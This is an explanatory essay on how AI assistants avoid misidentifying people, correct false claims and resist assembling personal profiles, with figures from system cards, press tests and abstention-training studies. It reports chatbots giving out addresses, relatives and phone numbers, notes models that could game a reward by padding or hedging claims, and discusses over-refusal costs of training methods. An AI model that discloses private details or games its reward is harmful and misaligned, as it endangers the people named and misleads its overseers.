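|---|---|---|
| Name only | 199 | 0.5% |
| Name and town | 3.98 | 20% |
| Name, town and a detail shared by 1 in 100 | 0.04 | 96% |
| All of these and a detail shared by 1 in 8 | 0.005 | 99.5% |

A matching name and town would point to the wrong woman here four times out of five, though many people would treat it as proof. Even 96 per cent certainty is below the 99.5 per cent that an assistant should require before it attributes a conviction to someone, and it would need a third detail to reach that level.

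The calculation assumes that the landlord is equally likely to be asking about any of the 200, that only one has a reported conviction, that the report is accurate and its details still apply, and that the matching details are independent. The last assumption is probably the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the second detail is that both women went to the town's secondary school. Only 1 in 100 of all the Dana Ostrells went there, but half of those who live in the town did. Matching on the school then rules out only half of the coincidental matches, so the chance is about 33 per cent instead of 96.

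Surnames are also often concentrated in particular places, which makes a matching town weaker evidence. If the Ostrells are an old local family and 1 in 5 of the women called Dana Ostrell live in the town, a match raises the chance that a particular Dana Ostrell is the convicted woman to only about 2.5 per cent. MacIsaac is a common surname in Nova Scotia, so the surname and the region together were poor evidence that an article was about the fiddler. A match is also weaker evidence if the report is old, because the convicted woman may have moved. If the probability that she still lives in the town is only 60 per cent, a match raises the chance of having the right woman to 13 per cent instead of 20.

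The starting figure of 0.5 per cent can also be wrong. The chance is higher just after a trial, because many of the people who search for the name will be asking about the defendant. It is also higher for a rarer name, because fewer people share it. If only three people had Dana's name, a matching town would raise the chance to 96 per cent, but a match on the name alone would still be wrong two times out of three.

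An assistant rarely knows how many people share a name. Most of the 200 Dana Ostrells will barely appear on the web, but the one who was convicted has been in a newspaper. A search may therefore return only her, and the assistant may conclude that she is the only Dana Ostrell. Search results about only one person are weak evidence that nobody else has the name, particularly when the user is asking about someone who is not well known.

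This arithmetic doesn't help when an assistant mixes up the roles people played in a news story. The assistant could be certain that the Martin Bernklau named in an article is the man the user means, and still be wrong about what he did.

### From search results to a reply

The assistant should first look for signs that its results describe more than one person, such as two full-time jobs in distant towns in the same year, or a career that begins before the person could have left school. Different middle names or spellings can also help, as they might have with Jeffery and Jeffrey Battle. If the assistant needs a "however" or a "despite this" to connect two pages, it should check whether they are about the same person. One firm contradiction, such as a 25-year age gap, can outweigh several matching details.

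The assistant should then keep the facts from each page separate, labeled with their source, until something other than the name connects them. For Dana, that might mean one set of notes from the laboratory's staff page (dental technician, Leeds) and another from the newspaper (aged 61, Hull, convicted of drink-driving). The more harm an error would do, the stronger the connection must be. If a trade magazine mentions a Dana Ostrell who makes crowns in Leeds, the assistant can reasonably combine that with the staff page. It should never link the conviction to the technician on the name alone, even by saying they "may" be the same person.

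If the user could mean either woman, the assistant should ask which one without revealing the conviction. "Do you mean the dental technician or the one with the drink-driving conviction?" would tell a landlord about a conviction he had never heard of, and he might wonder about it whichever answer he gave. A better question is "I found more than one person called Dana Ostrell. Do you know what she does for a living?" If he answers that she is a dental technician, the assistant can use the staff page and leave out the newspaper report. If he doesn't know, the assistant should not guess which woman he means.

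The landlord may already have found the report and ask, "Is this her?" Refusing to answer won't protect Dana then, but comparing the two people might. The assistant could reply, "The report is about a 61-year-old in Hull, and the dental technician works in Leeds. I've found nothing that connects them except the name. You could ask her about it."

To avoid swapping roles, the assistant needs to find where the source states what each person did. Suppose a dentist charged patients for crowns that Dana's laboratory never made, and Dana testified for the prosecution. A report of the trial might contain her name, the word "fraud" and a prison sentence within a few lines. The assistant should check whom the report names as the defendant. Writing the report or being quoted in it is not evidence of guilt. If the report doesn't make Dana's role clear, the assistant should not guess. Even if her role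 is clear, the assistant need not mention her testimony to a landlord who asks about her, because it has no bearing on the flat.

This procedure will sometimes leave out a conviction that does belong to the person the user asked about, and the landlord might have had a fair reason to want to know about it. But if the assistant warned landlords whenever the name and town matched, it would, on the figures above, accuse four innocent women for every one it identified correctly. A landlord who needs to know about convictions would do better with an official check, where the law allows one, because it should identify people by more than a name.

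### When the user says "that's not me"

Suppose the assistant gets it wrong anyway. Dana asks about herself, reads that she has a drink-driving conviction, and writes, "That's not me." The assistant can't confirm that she is Dana, but it doesn't need to in order to check whether it had good grounds for the claim. It should go back to the claim's source.

If the claim came from memory, the assistant should withdraw it completely: "I had no reliable source for that, and I shouldn't have said it." It should not add that the conviction must belong to another Dana Ostrell, because it may have made up the conviction, in which case it would be making up a person too.

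An apology does little for the person misdescribed unless the assistant also corrects the facts. If the claim came from a page about someone else, the assistant should withdraw it and separate the two people: "That report is about a 61-year-old Dana Ostrell in Hull. Nothing in it connects her with the dental technician in Leeds, and I was wrong to combine them." If the assistant mixed up people's roles in a story, it should say what the source reports, for example that Dana was a witness and someone else was the defendant.

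The correction also has to last for the rest of the conversation. A chatbot normally works from the earlier messages each time it replies, so its input still contains the false sentence along with the correction. If Dana later asks for a short professional biography, the conviction could reappear. The assistant can make this less likely by stating clearly which facts belong to whom, and it should check the biography against that statement.

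The assistant should not promise a lasting fix. A correction in one conversation does not normally change the model, so the landlord could still get the old answer tomorrow. A note saved to Dana's account affects only her own conversations. "I've corrected this and it won't happen again" would therefore be another false statement, and it might persuade her not to complain. Even an apology from the company itself may guarantee little. Keene alleges that the Butner claim came back a year after he first complained to Google. The assistant could say instead, "I won't repeat it in this conversation, but I can't change what other people are told. You could save a copy of my earlier answer and report it to the developer." The developer then has to make the lasting correction through its complaints process.

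When a user denies that a report is about them, the assistant should check the match again, but it doesn't always have to withdraw the claim. Suppose a court report gives Dana's full name, age and laboratory, and the user writes, "That's not me." The denial is some evidence that the report is wrong or about someone else, because people know their own histories and newspapers make mistakes. But someone with a real conviction has a strong reason to deny it, and the user might not be Dana. If the details still match, the assistant can say, "The report gives the same name, age and employer. You say it isn't about you, and I can't verify that. If the report is wrong, you can ask the newspaper to correct it."

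After that, the assistant doesn't need to keep mentioning the conviction, but it should not say she has a clean record just because she insists. Chatbots tend to back down when users push back, and someone could show an employer a screenshot of such a reply as if it were an official clearance.

A landlord may also relay the denial, writing, "She says that wasn't her." The assistant should check its sources again and suggest that he show Dana the report and hear her explanation before he decides. MacIsaac found out what Google had published about him because the First Nation confronted him with it. Unless somebody shows Dana the report, she can't point out that she is thirty years younger than the woman in it, or that she has never lived in Hull.

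## Searching without assembling a profile

An assistant can find the right Dana Ostrell, copy every page about her accurately, and still harm her by combining the scattered facts into a single profile. Privacy scholars call this aggregation. It can take a person hours or days by hand, but a research agent, an assistant that runs many searches on its own and writes up the results, can do it in minutes.

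### Four harmless facts

Suppose four web pages mention Dana. Her laboratory's staff page gives her workplace. A running club's results page lists her among its Tuesday evening runners. A primary school's newsletter names her among the parents who helped at the summer fair. A letter about parking, published by the council, gives her street. Each page has an ordinary reason to exist, and Dana might not mind a stranger reading any one of them.

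| Facts combined | What a stranger could work out |
|---|---|
| Workplace and street | When she is probably out of the house |
| School and street | Where she and her child probably are on school mornings |
| Running club and street | An evening each week when she comes home late |
| All four | Much of her week, with places and rough times |

None of the pages contains a timetable, but the four together come close to one. If R stands for the harm that a hostile person could do with the facts in brackets, then

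R(workplace, club, school, street) > R(workplace) + R(club) + R(school) + R(street)

An assistant that checks each fact separately misses the added harm of combining them. That added harm tends to grow as facts accumulate, because four facts make six pairs and ten facts make 45.

The same details help an assistant tell Dana from another woman with her name, so an assistant that checks identity carefully may read more about her than it should repeat.

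### Obscurity, aggregation and a search by name

In *Reporters Committee*, a 1989 decision about an FBI record, the US Supreme Court called this kind of protection "practical obscurity", meaning that a fact can be technically public and still protected by the effort of finding it. The record belonged to Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI had released the records of three of his relatives after they died, but would not release his while he was alive. The Court also noted that the FBI kept these records until their subjects turned 80, long after other people would have forgotten the arrests.

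The ruling has two limits. It interpreted a law about what the government must release, so it does not stop a private company from compiling the same facts. The journalists also had a serious reason to ask, and obscurity protects both people like Dana and people who deserve scrutiny.

The law professor Daniel Solove treated aggregation as a harm of its own in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006). He argues that people give out facts about themselves in pieces and expect limits on what others know. Combining the pieces violates that expectation even if nobody reveals a secret. A profile can also mislead because it omits the circumstances in which each fact arose, so a landlord who reads four facts about Dana may overestimate how well he knows her.

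European law went further and put a duty on a private company. In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper items about an auction of his home to recover social security debts he had long since settled. The Spanish data protection authority took no action against the newspaper, because it had published the items lawfully, but upheld the complaint against Google (Serdaroglu, 2025, *From Search Engines to Large Language Models*).

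The EU's Court of Justice sided with him in *Google Spain* (2014). It reasoned that searching for a person's name gives anyone a structured overview of what the web holds about that person, which lets them build "a more or less detailed profile". Without the search engine, they could have connected the pieces only with great difficulty, if at all. Google therefore has to remove such links from the results for a person's name on request, even if the linked page is lawful and stays online. The person's rights usually outweigh the public's interest in finding the page, though the public's interest can prevail if the person has a role in public life. Google's commercial interest alone cannot justify keeping the links.

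The complaint concerned one outdated fact, so the Court's reasoning about profiles went well beyond the case. The Court's remedy is a useful model for an assistant. The auction notices remain in the newspaper's archive, where someone researching auctions can still find them, but they no longer appear in a search for the man's name. An assistant could likewise use the running club's results to answer a question about a race, and leave them out when someone asks who Dana is.

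### "It was already public"

The obvious reply is that Dana has lost nothing, because anyone could already read all four pages. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, recalls that American cities once delivered a book of residents' numbers and addresses to every home, and people thought it normal. Harrison Dupré notes that the people-search databases now selling such details online generally break no US federal privacy law, although the OECD monitor called Grok's disclosures a clear violation of privacy and human rights. It seems odd to stop a chatbot from giving out an address that a website may legally sell.

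But the phone book covered one city, left out people who asked to be unlisted, and did not connect a name with a child's school. Anyone who wanted all four facts about Dana had to know where to look and spend perhaps two hours finding them. For 500 applicants, that would take 1,000 hours, so no letting agent would do it. If a research agent needs two minutes per person, the job takes under 17 hours, and nobody has to watch it.

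Those times are invented, but researchers have measured a similar saving in time and money. In *Beyond Memorization* (2024), Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 and other models infer traits such as location, income and occupation from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time, and it worked at roughly 240 times the speed of human investigators and a hundredth of the cost.

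When profiles are easier to assemble, different people also look for them. When a profile took hours, only somebody with a strong motive would make one. Now a patient angry about a badly fitting crown can ask for one on impulse. A determined stalker is affected least, since he would have spent the two hours anyway. An assistant that declines to assemble profiles therefore protects Dana mainly from impulsive and bulk searches, and only delays the most dangerous person. That is still worthwhile, but the reply doesn't account for it because it treats every fact as either public or secret.

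### Developers' own tests

OpenAI's deep research is a ChatGPT feature that works through many web pages and writes a cited report. The safety document published with it, the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), warns that details which reveal little individually can together give "an unexpectedly comprehensive view" of someone's life. OpenAI updated its rules on personal data, created new training examples and added a blocklist outside the model, but did not publish the list's contents. It then tested the system on 55 prompts written by hand and 200 generated by software.

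| Prompts | Score with protections | Score of the "rails free" version | Approximate failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 written by hand | 0.96 | 0.69 | 2 instead of 17 |
| 200 generated | 0.98 | 0.78 | 4 instead of 44 |

OpenAI does not define "rails free", but it seems to mean the model without these protections. The failure counts are based on the assumption that each prompt either passed or failed. On that assumption, the protections removed about nine failures in ten. This is a large effect, but two failures in 55 are still compatible with a true failure rate above 10 per cent.

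The scores do not show how well deep research handles aggregation itself. OpenAI does not say how many prompts asked for a profile instead of a single private detail, or whether any tested for over-refusal. If none did, a model that refused every question about a person would score 1.0.

The same document shows how much search improves an assistant's knowledge of people. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people with publicly available answers, deep research was right 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for GPT-4o. Some of its "errors" were correct answers missing from the test's answer key, such as additional children of a well-known person. This thoroughness helps the user, but a private individual might not want an assistant to be so thorough about their children.

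ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could operate websites as well as read them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it should not go online to "fetch or infer" personal data that people strongly expect to be private. Because this includes inferring data, it covers Dana's timetable even though no page contains one. The agent handled 98.5 per cent of privacy-invading tasks correctly. It also passed all ten manual tests of whether it would refuse to make decisions about housing, jobs or credit based on highly sensitive personal data.

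On a harder set of conversations with many messages, the agent scored 0.932 for personal data, so about 7 in 100 of its replies broke OpenAI's policy. An earlier model, o3, scored 0.925. OpenAI designed the set to be difficult, so the agent should break the policy less often in everyday use.

Later published results are less detailed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on personal data close to o3's and attributes the small differences to noise. The main table of disallowed content in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has nine categories, including harassment and extremism, but not personal data. OpenAI may still run the tests, but Dana cannot learn from that table whether a model that is better at research also protects her better.

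### Tests by reporters and academics

Some of Grok's replies in the Futurism test of December 2025 came close to a full profile. When given just a first name, a last name and the word "address", Grok returned one person's current home, earlier homes, workplace, email and phone number. Another reply named several of the person's children. Grok refused outright only once, and in two cases it offered a choice between two lists of people with their contact details.

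In May 2026, the Gizmodo reporter Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave a real number he no longer used, apparently from a PDF of a records request he had sent to a US government agency in 2016. It also gave his old address from the same document. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one that belonged to a different Matt Novak. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his number, and Grok still refused when he said it was a matter of life and death.

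In December, Grok had disclosed addresses and ChatGPT had declined, the reverse of this result. The tests used different people and wording, and Novak is a journalist with a long public record, so the results are poor evidence that either company improved or got worse. Developers should still not assume that an assistant that refuses in one press test will also refuse when asked about someone else.

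MIT Technology Review reported another case that month. Meira Gilbert, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, asked Gemini for the contact details of her friend and collaborator Yael Eiger. Gemini gave an overview of Eiger's research, as Gilbert expected, and then Eiger's personal phone number. Eiger had put the number online a year earlier for a single workshop and had not expected it to appear so prominently. The two are now studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

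Academic studies have tested more people under more controlled conditions. For a 2024 study of automated phishing, Heiding and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for information about volunteers and wrote a profile of each. It found accurate and useful information in 88 per cent of cases and wrote an inaccurate profile in 4 per cent. In *When LLMs Go Online* (2025), Hanna Kim and colleagues had agents with web tools collect personal details about academics, and up to 95.9 per cent of the details were correct. A dental technician would probably be harder to profile, because academics publish a lot about themselves to help people reach them.

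*MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models can connect scattered details about a person. The researchers invented 40 people, spread each one's details over images and text, and asked more than 50 models to work out which details belonged together. About 60 per cent of widely used models could do this, with accuracy of up to 80 per cent. Refusals counted as failures, so many models were both able and willing to connect the details. Models connected more when told to reason step by step, and their protections varied between English and Chinese. The models did not have to search for the details, so the study cannot show how often an agent would find enough about Dana to connect. Newer models are probably better at the task.

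### Limits on search and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to answer only the question asked. If someone asks whether Dana is registered, the assistant reads the register and ignores the school newsletter that appeared in the same search. This alone would have kept the relatives out of many of Grok's replies. Honest users miss useful information they didn't think to request, such as news that the laboratory has moved, but they can ask a follow-up question. The rule fails when the user asks for a profile, as in "Find everything you can about Dana Ostrell." The assistant can then give her published job and ask what the user needs to know.

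A developer can also limit the number of searches. Suppose that one search in five about somebody like Dana returns a page that reveals her home or routine, and that the searches are independent. The chance that the assistant has retrieved at least one such page after n searches is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20 per cent after one search, 49 per cent after three and 99 per cent after twenty. These figures are invented, but the chance rises with each search, which is why a research agent needs stricter rules than a chatbot that searches once.

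A low limit on searches can lead to mistaken identity, because the assistant may need several to tell the Dana in Leeds from the Dana in Hull. Cutting those searches could protect her address but attach another woman's conviction to her. It would also hamper a reporter who is checking a serious allegation. A better rule is for the assistant to stop searching once it has answered the question, run extra searches only to confirm identity, and leave their results out of the reply unless the user needs them.

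Excluding people-search sites removes the pages that have already compiled most of a profile. Users who want to trace a lost cousin or serve court papers lose a quick way to do so and may have to pay for one. But Novak's old number came from a government records request and Eiger's from a workshop, so blocking people-search sites would probably have protected neither of them. Blocking the sites during a search also doesn't change what is in a model's training data. MIT Technology Review found that 31 of the 578 data brokers registered in California had reported sharing or selling consumer data to developers of generative AI within the past year.

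Withholding contact and location details, wherever they come from, would have covered both cases. Gemini did this well for Novak, refusing his phone number but offering email addresses that he had chosen to publish. A filter that matched only strings shaped like phone numbers would hide a plumber's business line and miss details such as Novak's username on the messaging app Signal, which Perplexity gave out while refusing his number. It might also miss a request for the owner of a given number. When Novak entered a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini named him and the other four assistants would not.

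Workplaces are the hardest location to handle. EPIC's *Dear Chatbots, Don’t Fuel Data Broker-Driven Doxxing* lists home addresses, work addresses and children's schools among the details that help violent people find their targets. Yet a dentist has good reason to ask where Dana works, and her employer publishes the answer. An assistant can reasonably give a published workplace when the question is about someone's work, and withhold it when the user wants to know where to find the person. This leaves some risk for people who have fled a violent partner, but a rule that removed that risk would prevent the assistant from answering most professional questions.

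These limits all fail if the assistant forgets what it has already said, because a user can ask for Dana's four facts one at a time, and each answer may be acceptable by itself. Before it replies, the assistant should consider what the new fact would reveal when combined with everything it has already told this user about her. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on a related problem, in which harmful intent becomes clear only from the conversation as a whole. The tests concern self-harm and violence, and OpenAI reports significant gains on them. They also cover a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations.

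Checking whether a user's questions add up to a profile will sometimes cast suspicion on an innocent user, such as a friend who asks about Dana's week to plan a surprise party. If the developer connects separate conversations to do this, it must also record whom each user has asked about, which creates a small profile of the user. Deleting that record soon and limiting its use would reduce the privacy risk. A patient stalker can still avoid detection by asking four different chatbots one question each.

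If a user who claims to be Dana asks for a profile of her, an assistant should treat that user as a stranger, just as it should if the user asks for her address. Novak asked for his own number, and only Grok mentioned that he seemed to be asking about himself. A matching account name would prove little, since a former partner may still know Dana's password or can open an account in her name.

This rule is hard on people who sensibly want to know what a stranger could find about them. The assistant can explain how to search for oneself and how to ask a people-search site or data broker to delete an entry. It doesn't print the address or confirm that a particular site has it, so the real Dana has to do some of the work herself.

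### From a licence to a routine

A dentist in Leeds is thinking of sending work to Dana's laboratory and asks, "Is Dana Ostrell a registered dental technician?" The assistant finds her entry in the public register of the General Dental Council, the UK regulator, checks that the details fit, and reports that she is registered. Its search also returns the running club's results, but it leaves them out and does not hint that it has seen them.

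The dentist then asks whether the Council has ever disciplined her. That is a fair question about her professional conduct, so the assistant checks the published decisions and reports what it finds. If it finds none, it says so and adds that older decisions may no longer be online.

The third question is "Which days is she in, and when does she finish? I want to drop off some impressions." The stated purpose is plausible, but Dana doesn't need to be there, because anyone at the laboratory can take a delivery. The assistant gives the laboratory's opening hours and published phone number, and suggests arranging the delivery with reception. It does not look for Dana's hours.

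Then the dentist writes, "What does she do after work? I think she runs with a club near there." The assistant should stop here. The answer is irrelevant to her licence and the delivery, and the dentist could use it with her workplace to work out when and where to find her outside work. The assistant could reply, "I can help with her registration or with getting work to the laboratory, but I won't look into what she does outside work." This avoids confirming that she belongs to a club or accusing the dentist, who may simply like running.

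Suppose the dentist asks again without naming her: "Which running clubs meet near the laboratory on weekday evenings?" The assistant could answer this for anyone at the start of a conversation. Here it is the previous question in a different form, so the assistant should decline, even though a dentist who only wants some exercise will have to look up the clubs elsewhere. The assistant can still answer another question about the register. If the dentist asks only about the clubs in a new conversation the next day, the assistant will probably list them, unless the developer has connected the two conversations.

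## Training the behaviour

A model follows a written rule about Dana Ostrell's home address only if training has made the right reply more likely than the wrong one. Developers first choose and clean the text that the model learns from. They then show it example replies to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), and finally let it write its own replies and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). Later stages can undo what the model learned in earlier ones.

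### Cleaning the training text

In an overview from August 2025, OpenAI describes how it keeps personal information out of its training text. It leaves out sites that mainly aggregate personal data. It removes duplicates, because a model is less likely to learn a private detail that appears fewer times. It then masks details such as names, phone numbers and emails with Privacy Filter, a tool built on its own language models. OpenAI designed the tool to use context, so that it hides a private individual's contact details but keeps an official business address. Anthropic says it may remove duplicates too, and that its crawler avoids password-protected pages. It acknowledges that some names, contact details and biographical details still get in.

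OpenAI says its filter has "state-of-the-art precision" but gives no figures. Precision measures how much of the text the filter masks is really personal, but it would be more useful for Dana to know how much personal information the filter misses. If the text contained 100 million private phone numbers and the filter caught 99 per cent of them, a million would remain. Excluding data brokers from the training text doesn't remove the school newsletter or the running club's results, and cleaning that text doesn't affect what an assistant finds when it searches.

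Cleaning also does little about false statements, and it might encourage some. If a filter masks Dana's employer but misses her name, the model may come to recognise the name without learning anything about her, which is when Claude 3.5 Haiku made things up. Removing duplicates could have a similar effect, because it turns some repeated facts into facts that appear only once, which Kalai and colleagues linked to errors. Neither company has published a test of this. Cleaning is still worth doing, because a model can't recite an address that wasn't in its training data, but later training stages have to teach it not to guess.

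### Finding out what a model knows

In ordinary fine-tuning, people write target replies that include facts the model never learned. This trains the model to state things it has no basis for. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to prevent this in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong.

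The researchers scored how well each model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. On factual questions from subject areas left out of training, the largest model scored 77, compared with 64 after ordinary fine-tuning. A smaller model did slightly worse than it did after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 75 instead of 78. Both models are now obsolete.

A second version of the method needs no correct answers. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the ten replies that gave each different answer, the uncertainty is

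u = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

If the model names ten different employers for Dana, u is ln 10, or about 2.3. If it names the same one ten times, u is 0. The half of the questions with the highest u got the "unsure" label. This is easy to do, but if a model repeats the same error about Dana, u would be 0 and training would teach the model to state the error with confidence. The "unsure" label also works poorly for accusations, because it teaches the model to say that someone was convicted of a crime and then hedge.

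For questions about people, a developer could combine the two versions:

1. Collect the names of public figures, of volunteers who agree to check facts about themselves, and of invented people. Using volunteers avoids compiling a secret file on private individuals.
2. With search off, ask the model each question 20 times in different wordings.
3. Group the questions by how often the model repeats its commonest answer, and check each group against the facts. Suppose that employers it names at least 18 times out of 20 are right 93 per cent of the time. That group passes the 90 per cent threshold for employers.
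4. Where a group passes, use the correct answer as the target. Everywhere else, write an abstention that leaves out the true answer, because a target that contained it would teach the model the fact.

For questions about private individuals' convictions, the developer can skip the sampling and always write an abstention, because hardly any answer from memory could reach 99.5 per cent.

The labels fit only the model that produced them, so a developer has to repeat the sampling for each new model. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) describes its "I don't know" dataset as model-specific for this reason. Answers from search need their own training examples, with the retrieved pages included in the prompt. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) bases the target response on what can be answered from the model's knowledge and the retrieved pages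 combined. For a question about Dana's employer, the target is an abstention if there are no pages and the laboratory's name if the prompt includes the laboratory's staff page.

### Refusing about some people and not others

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refuse*, tried to make a model stop answering questions about particular people while still answering questions about everyone else. They took 466 people from Wikipedia whom a small Llama 3 model could answer questions about accurately, and chose about a tenth of them to protect. When they trained the model to say "I don't know" about those people, it also started refusing questions about the others.

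Putting the name in the refusal, as in "Sorry, I'm unable to discuss Darrell Hammond," gave a better balance. Questions were also moved from one person to another so that the model met similar questions about protected and unprotected people. In the version with the best overall score, the model lost 94 per cent of its accuracy on the protected people and kept 68 per cent on the rest.

The method reduces accuracy on everyone else by a third, which is a serious drawback. It also needs a list of names, and nobody would put Dana on it until she complained. A refusal that singles her out would then reveal to users that she is on the list. But swapping names is useful for general training, because it stops the model from learning that a question about someone's employer always gets the same kind of reply.

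### Why adding abstentions is not enough

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) changed the ordinary answers in a training set as well as adding refusals. They split 3,468 target replies into separate claims. A stronger model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions drew a supporting answer and no more than two drew a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrote the reply without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little was left.

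They tested the method on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, by asking for biographies of 500 people who have Wikipedia pages.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |
| Claims that Wikipedia supported | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Share of claims supported, when the model answered | 36% | 56% |
| FActScore, with each refusal counted as perfect | 34 | 76 |

The average score in the last row makes the method look better than it is because it includes refusals. The biographies that the model did write averaged about 52, so a typical one was still nearly half unsupported. The refusals were mostly appropriate, since almost all of them concerned subjects that the ordinary model had made things up about.

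In a comparison more relevant to planning a training set, the researchers kept 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary replies and varied only the share of facts in the ordinary replies that the model already knew. When it knew all of them, the trained model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When it knew half, it refused 13, and when it knew none, it refused 4. The refusals had almost no effect when the other examples taught the model to state things it didn't know. A developer who adds a few hundred abstentions about people like Dana and leaves the rest of the data alone may see little change.

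The method has side effects. The trained model refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. On one set of questions, half of which mentioned invented things, 37 per cent of its refusals were to questions it could have answered, compared with 32 per cent for a model given ordinary fine-tuning.

Abstention also transfers poorly from one subject to another, and further fine-tuning can erode it, according to earlier findings cited in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026). Teaching a model to abstain on chemistry questions may therefore do little to make it abstain on questions about Dana.

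### Rewarding claims about people

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a scorer rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. The scoring rule for answers from memory can serve as the reward, so that a wrong answer about someone's employer loses 9 points.

Suppose the model's guesses about private individuals are right 20 per cent of the time and its answers about public figures 95 per cent of the time. Answering earns an average of 0.2 − 9 × 0.8 = −7 points for a private individual and 0.95 − 9 × 0.05 = 0.5 for a public figure. If every training question is about a private individual, the model can get the best available score by abstaining on everyone, without learning to distinguish private individuals from public figures.

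Adding the same questions about public figures gives the model an incentive to learn to tell them from private individuals. But an unnecessary abstention loses only half a point, while a guess about a private individual such as Dana loses seven. When the model can't tell which kind of person a name belongs to, answering gives a higher expected score only if the chance of a public figure is above 93 per cent. A developer can lower that threshold to 67 per cent by adding a further 3-point penalty for abstaining on a public figure. The penalty should apply only to questions that the model reliably answered during sampling. Otherwise, it will encourage guesses about facts the model doesn't reliably know, such as a minor politician's birthday.

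The mix of questions also matters before reinforcement learning begins. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses about equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in its initial supervised stage, so that the model doesn't start with a bias towards either.

A model can exploit the reward in other ways. If each correct claim earns a point, it can name a false employer, add ten safe remarks about dentistry and still get a positive score, so the scorer should count only claims that answer the question. If the scorer doesn't penalise hedged claims, the model will learn to write "may have been convicted". The scorer is often another language model with no more information about Dana than the first, so it may accept any plausible job. Questions about invented people avoid that problem, because every specific claim about them is false.

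The scoring rule would give a point for Dana's correct home address, so disclosing an address needs its own penalty, whether or not the address is right. If the address is on a page in the model's context, "I don't know" should also lose points, because it is untrue.

### What training for reasoning does to abstention

Many developers now use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, rewarding a model when its final answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested how this affects abstention, which means declining to answer. They collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as what dose of a drug to give a dog whose weight the user hasn't mentioned. They then compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average, and they were worse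 at abstaining even on maths questions. They often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer.

The models are old, and few of the questions resemble "Where does Dana work?" Becker and colleagues found the opposite pattern in OLMo 3, an open model with published intermediate versions. It refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after training on preferred replies, and 229 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always reduce abstention. The effect probably depends on what the developer rewards and which questions are used in training, so developers should measure abstention about people again after each stage.

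Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, repaired much of the damage in small reasoning models with a single example, a question about the cost of a payphone call that leaves out the initial rate. One copy of the model was given the problem with an instruction to abstain if it was unanswerable. A second copy was given only the problem, and training moved its word choices towards those of the first. After ten such updates, Qwen3-4B abstained on 86 per cent of unanswerable questions in a varied test, up from 47 per cent, and on 3 per cent of answerable ones, up from none.

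The method worked because the model could already detect missing information. Before training, it pointed out what was missing in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but still made up an answer in 43 per cent of those. Training cut that figure to under 5 per cent. When Li and Gu put the missing rate back into the example, the improvement disappeared.

This could help when a model partly detects that it has no information about Dana but answers anyway. It won't help when the model treats her name as familiar and registers no uncertainty. Li and Gu acknowledge that limit. Their questions also left necessary information out of the prompt, whereas a question about Dana depends on facts missing from the model's memory.

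### "I don't know" and "I won't say" inside a model

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines whether abstentions and refusals, which can look alike in writing, are also alike inside a model. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions. In each set, one question was unanswerable because it concerned something that doesn't exist, one was answerable but improper, and the other two were harmless versions of those. Twenty sets were about access to personal data, such as somebody's phone number.

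Refusals and abstentions share much of the same internal processing. The model seems to determine that it will withhold an answer before it determines why, which happens in its final layers. A detector trained on refusals recognised abstentions 80 to 86 per cent of the time, while one trained on abstentions recognised refusals only 58 to 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap that also included ambiguous questions, such as one about a film title that several films share. Training a model to ask which Dana Ostrell the user means could therefore affect how often it abstains.

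*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that abstention and refusal are distinct but not independent. Suppressing abstention by altering a model's internal activity also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Li and Gu did not see this problem, but they were strengthening abstention. A developer who wants an assistant to say "I don't know" less often should therefore check that it still refuses to give out addresses.

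This shared machinery is a good reason to train the two replies with separate examples. If a model sees only refusals, it may learn to withhold an answer about Dana but give the wrong reason. Lim and colleagues got replies like this when they asked Llama 3.1 who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. The model said it couldn't provide information on that when they pushed it towards refusal, and claimed there was no record of any such person when they pushed it towards abstention. Either reply would mislead a user who had asked about Dana's convictions, so the examples have to teach the wording as well as the decision to withhold.

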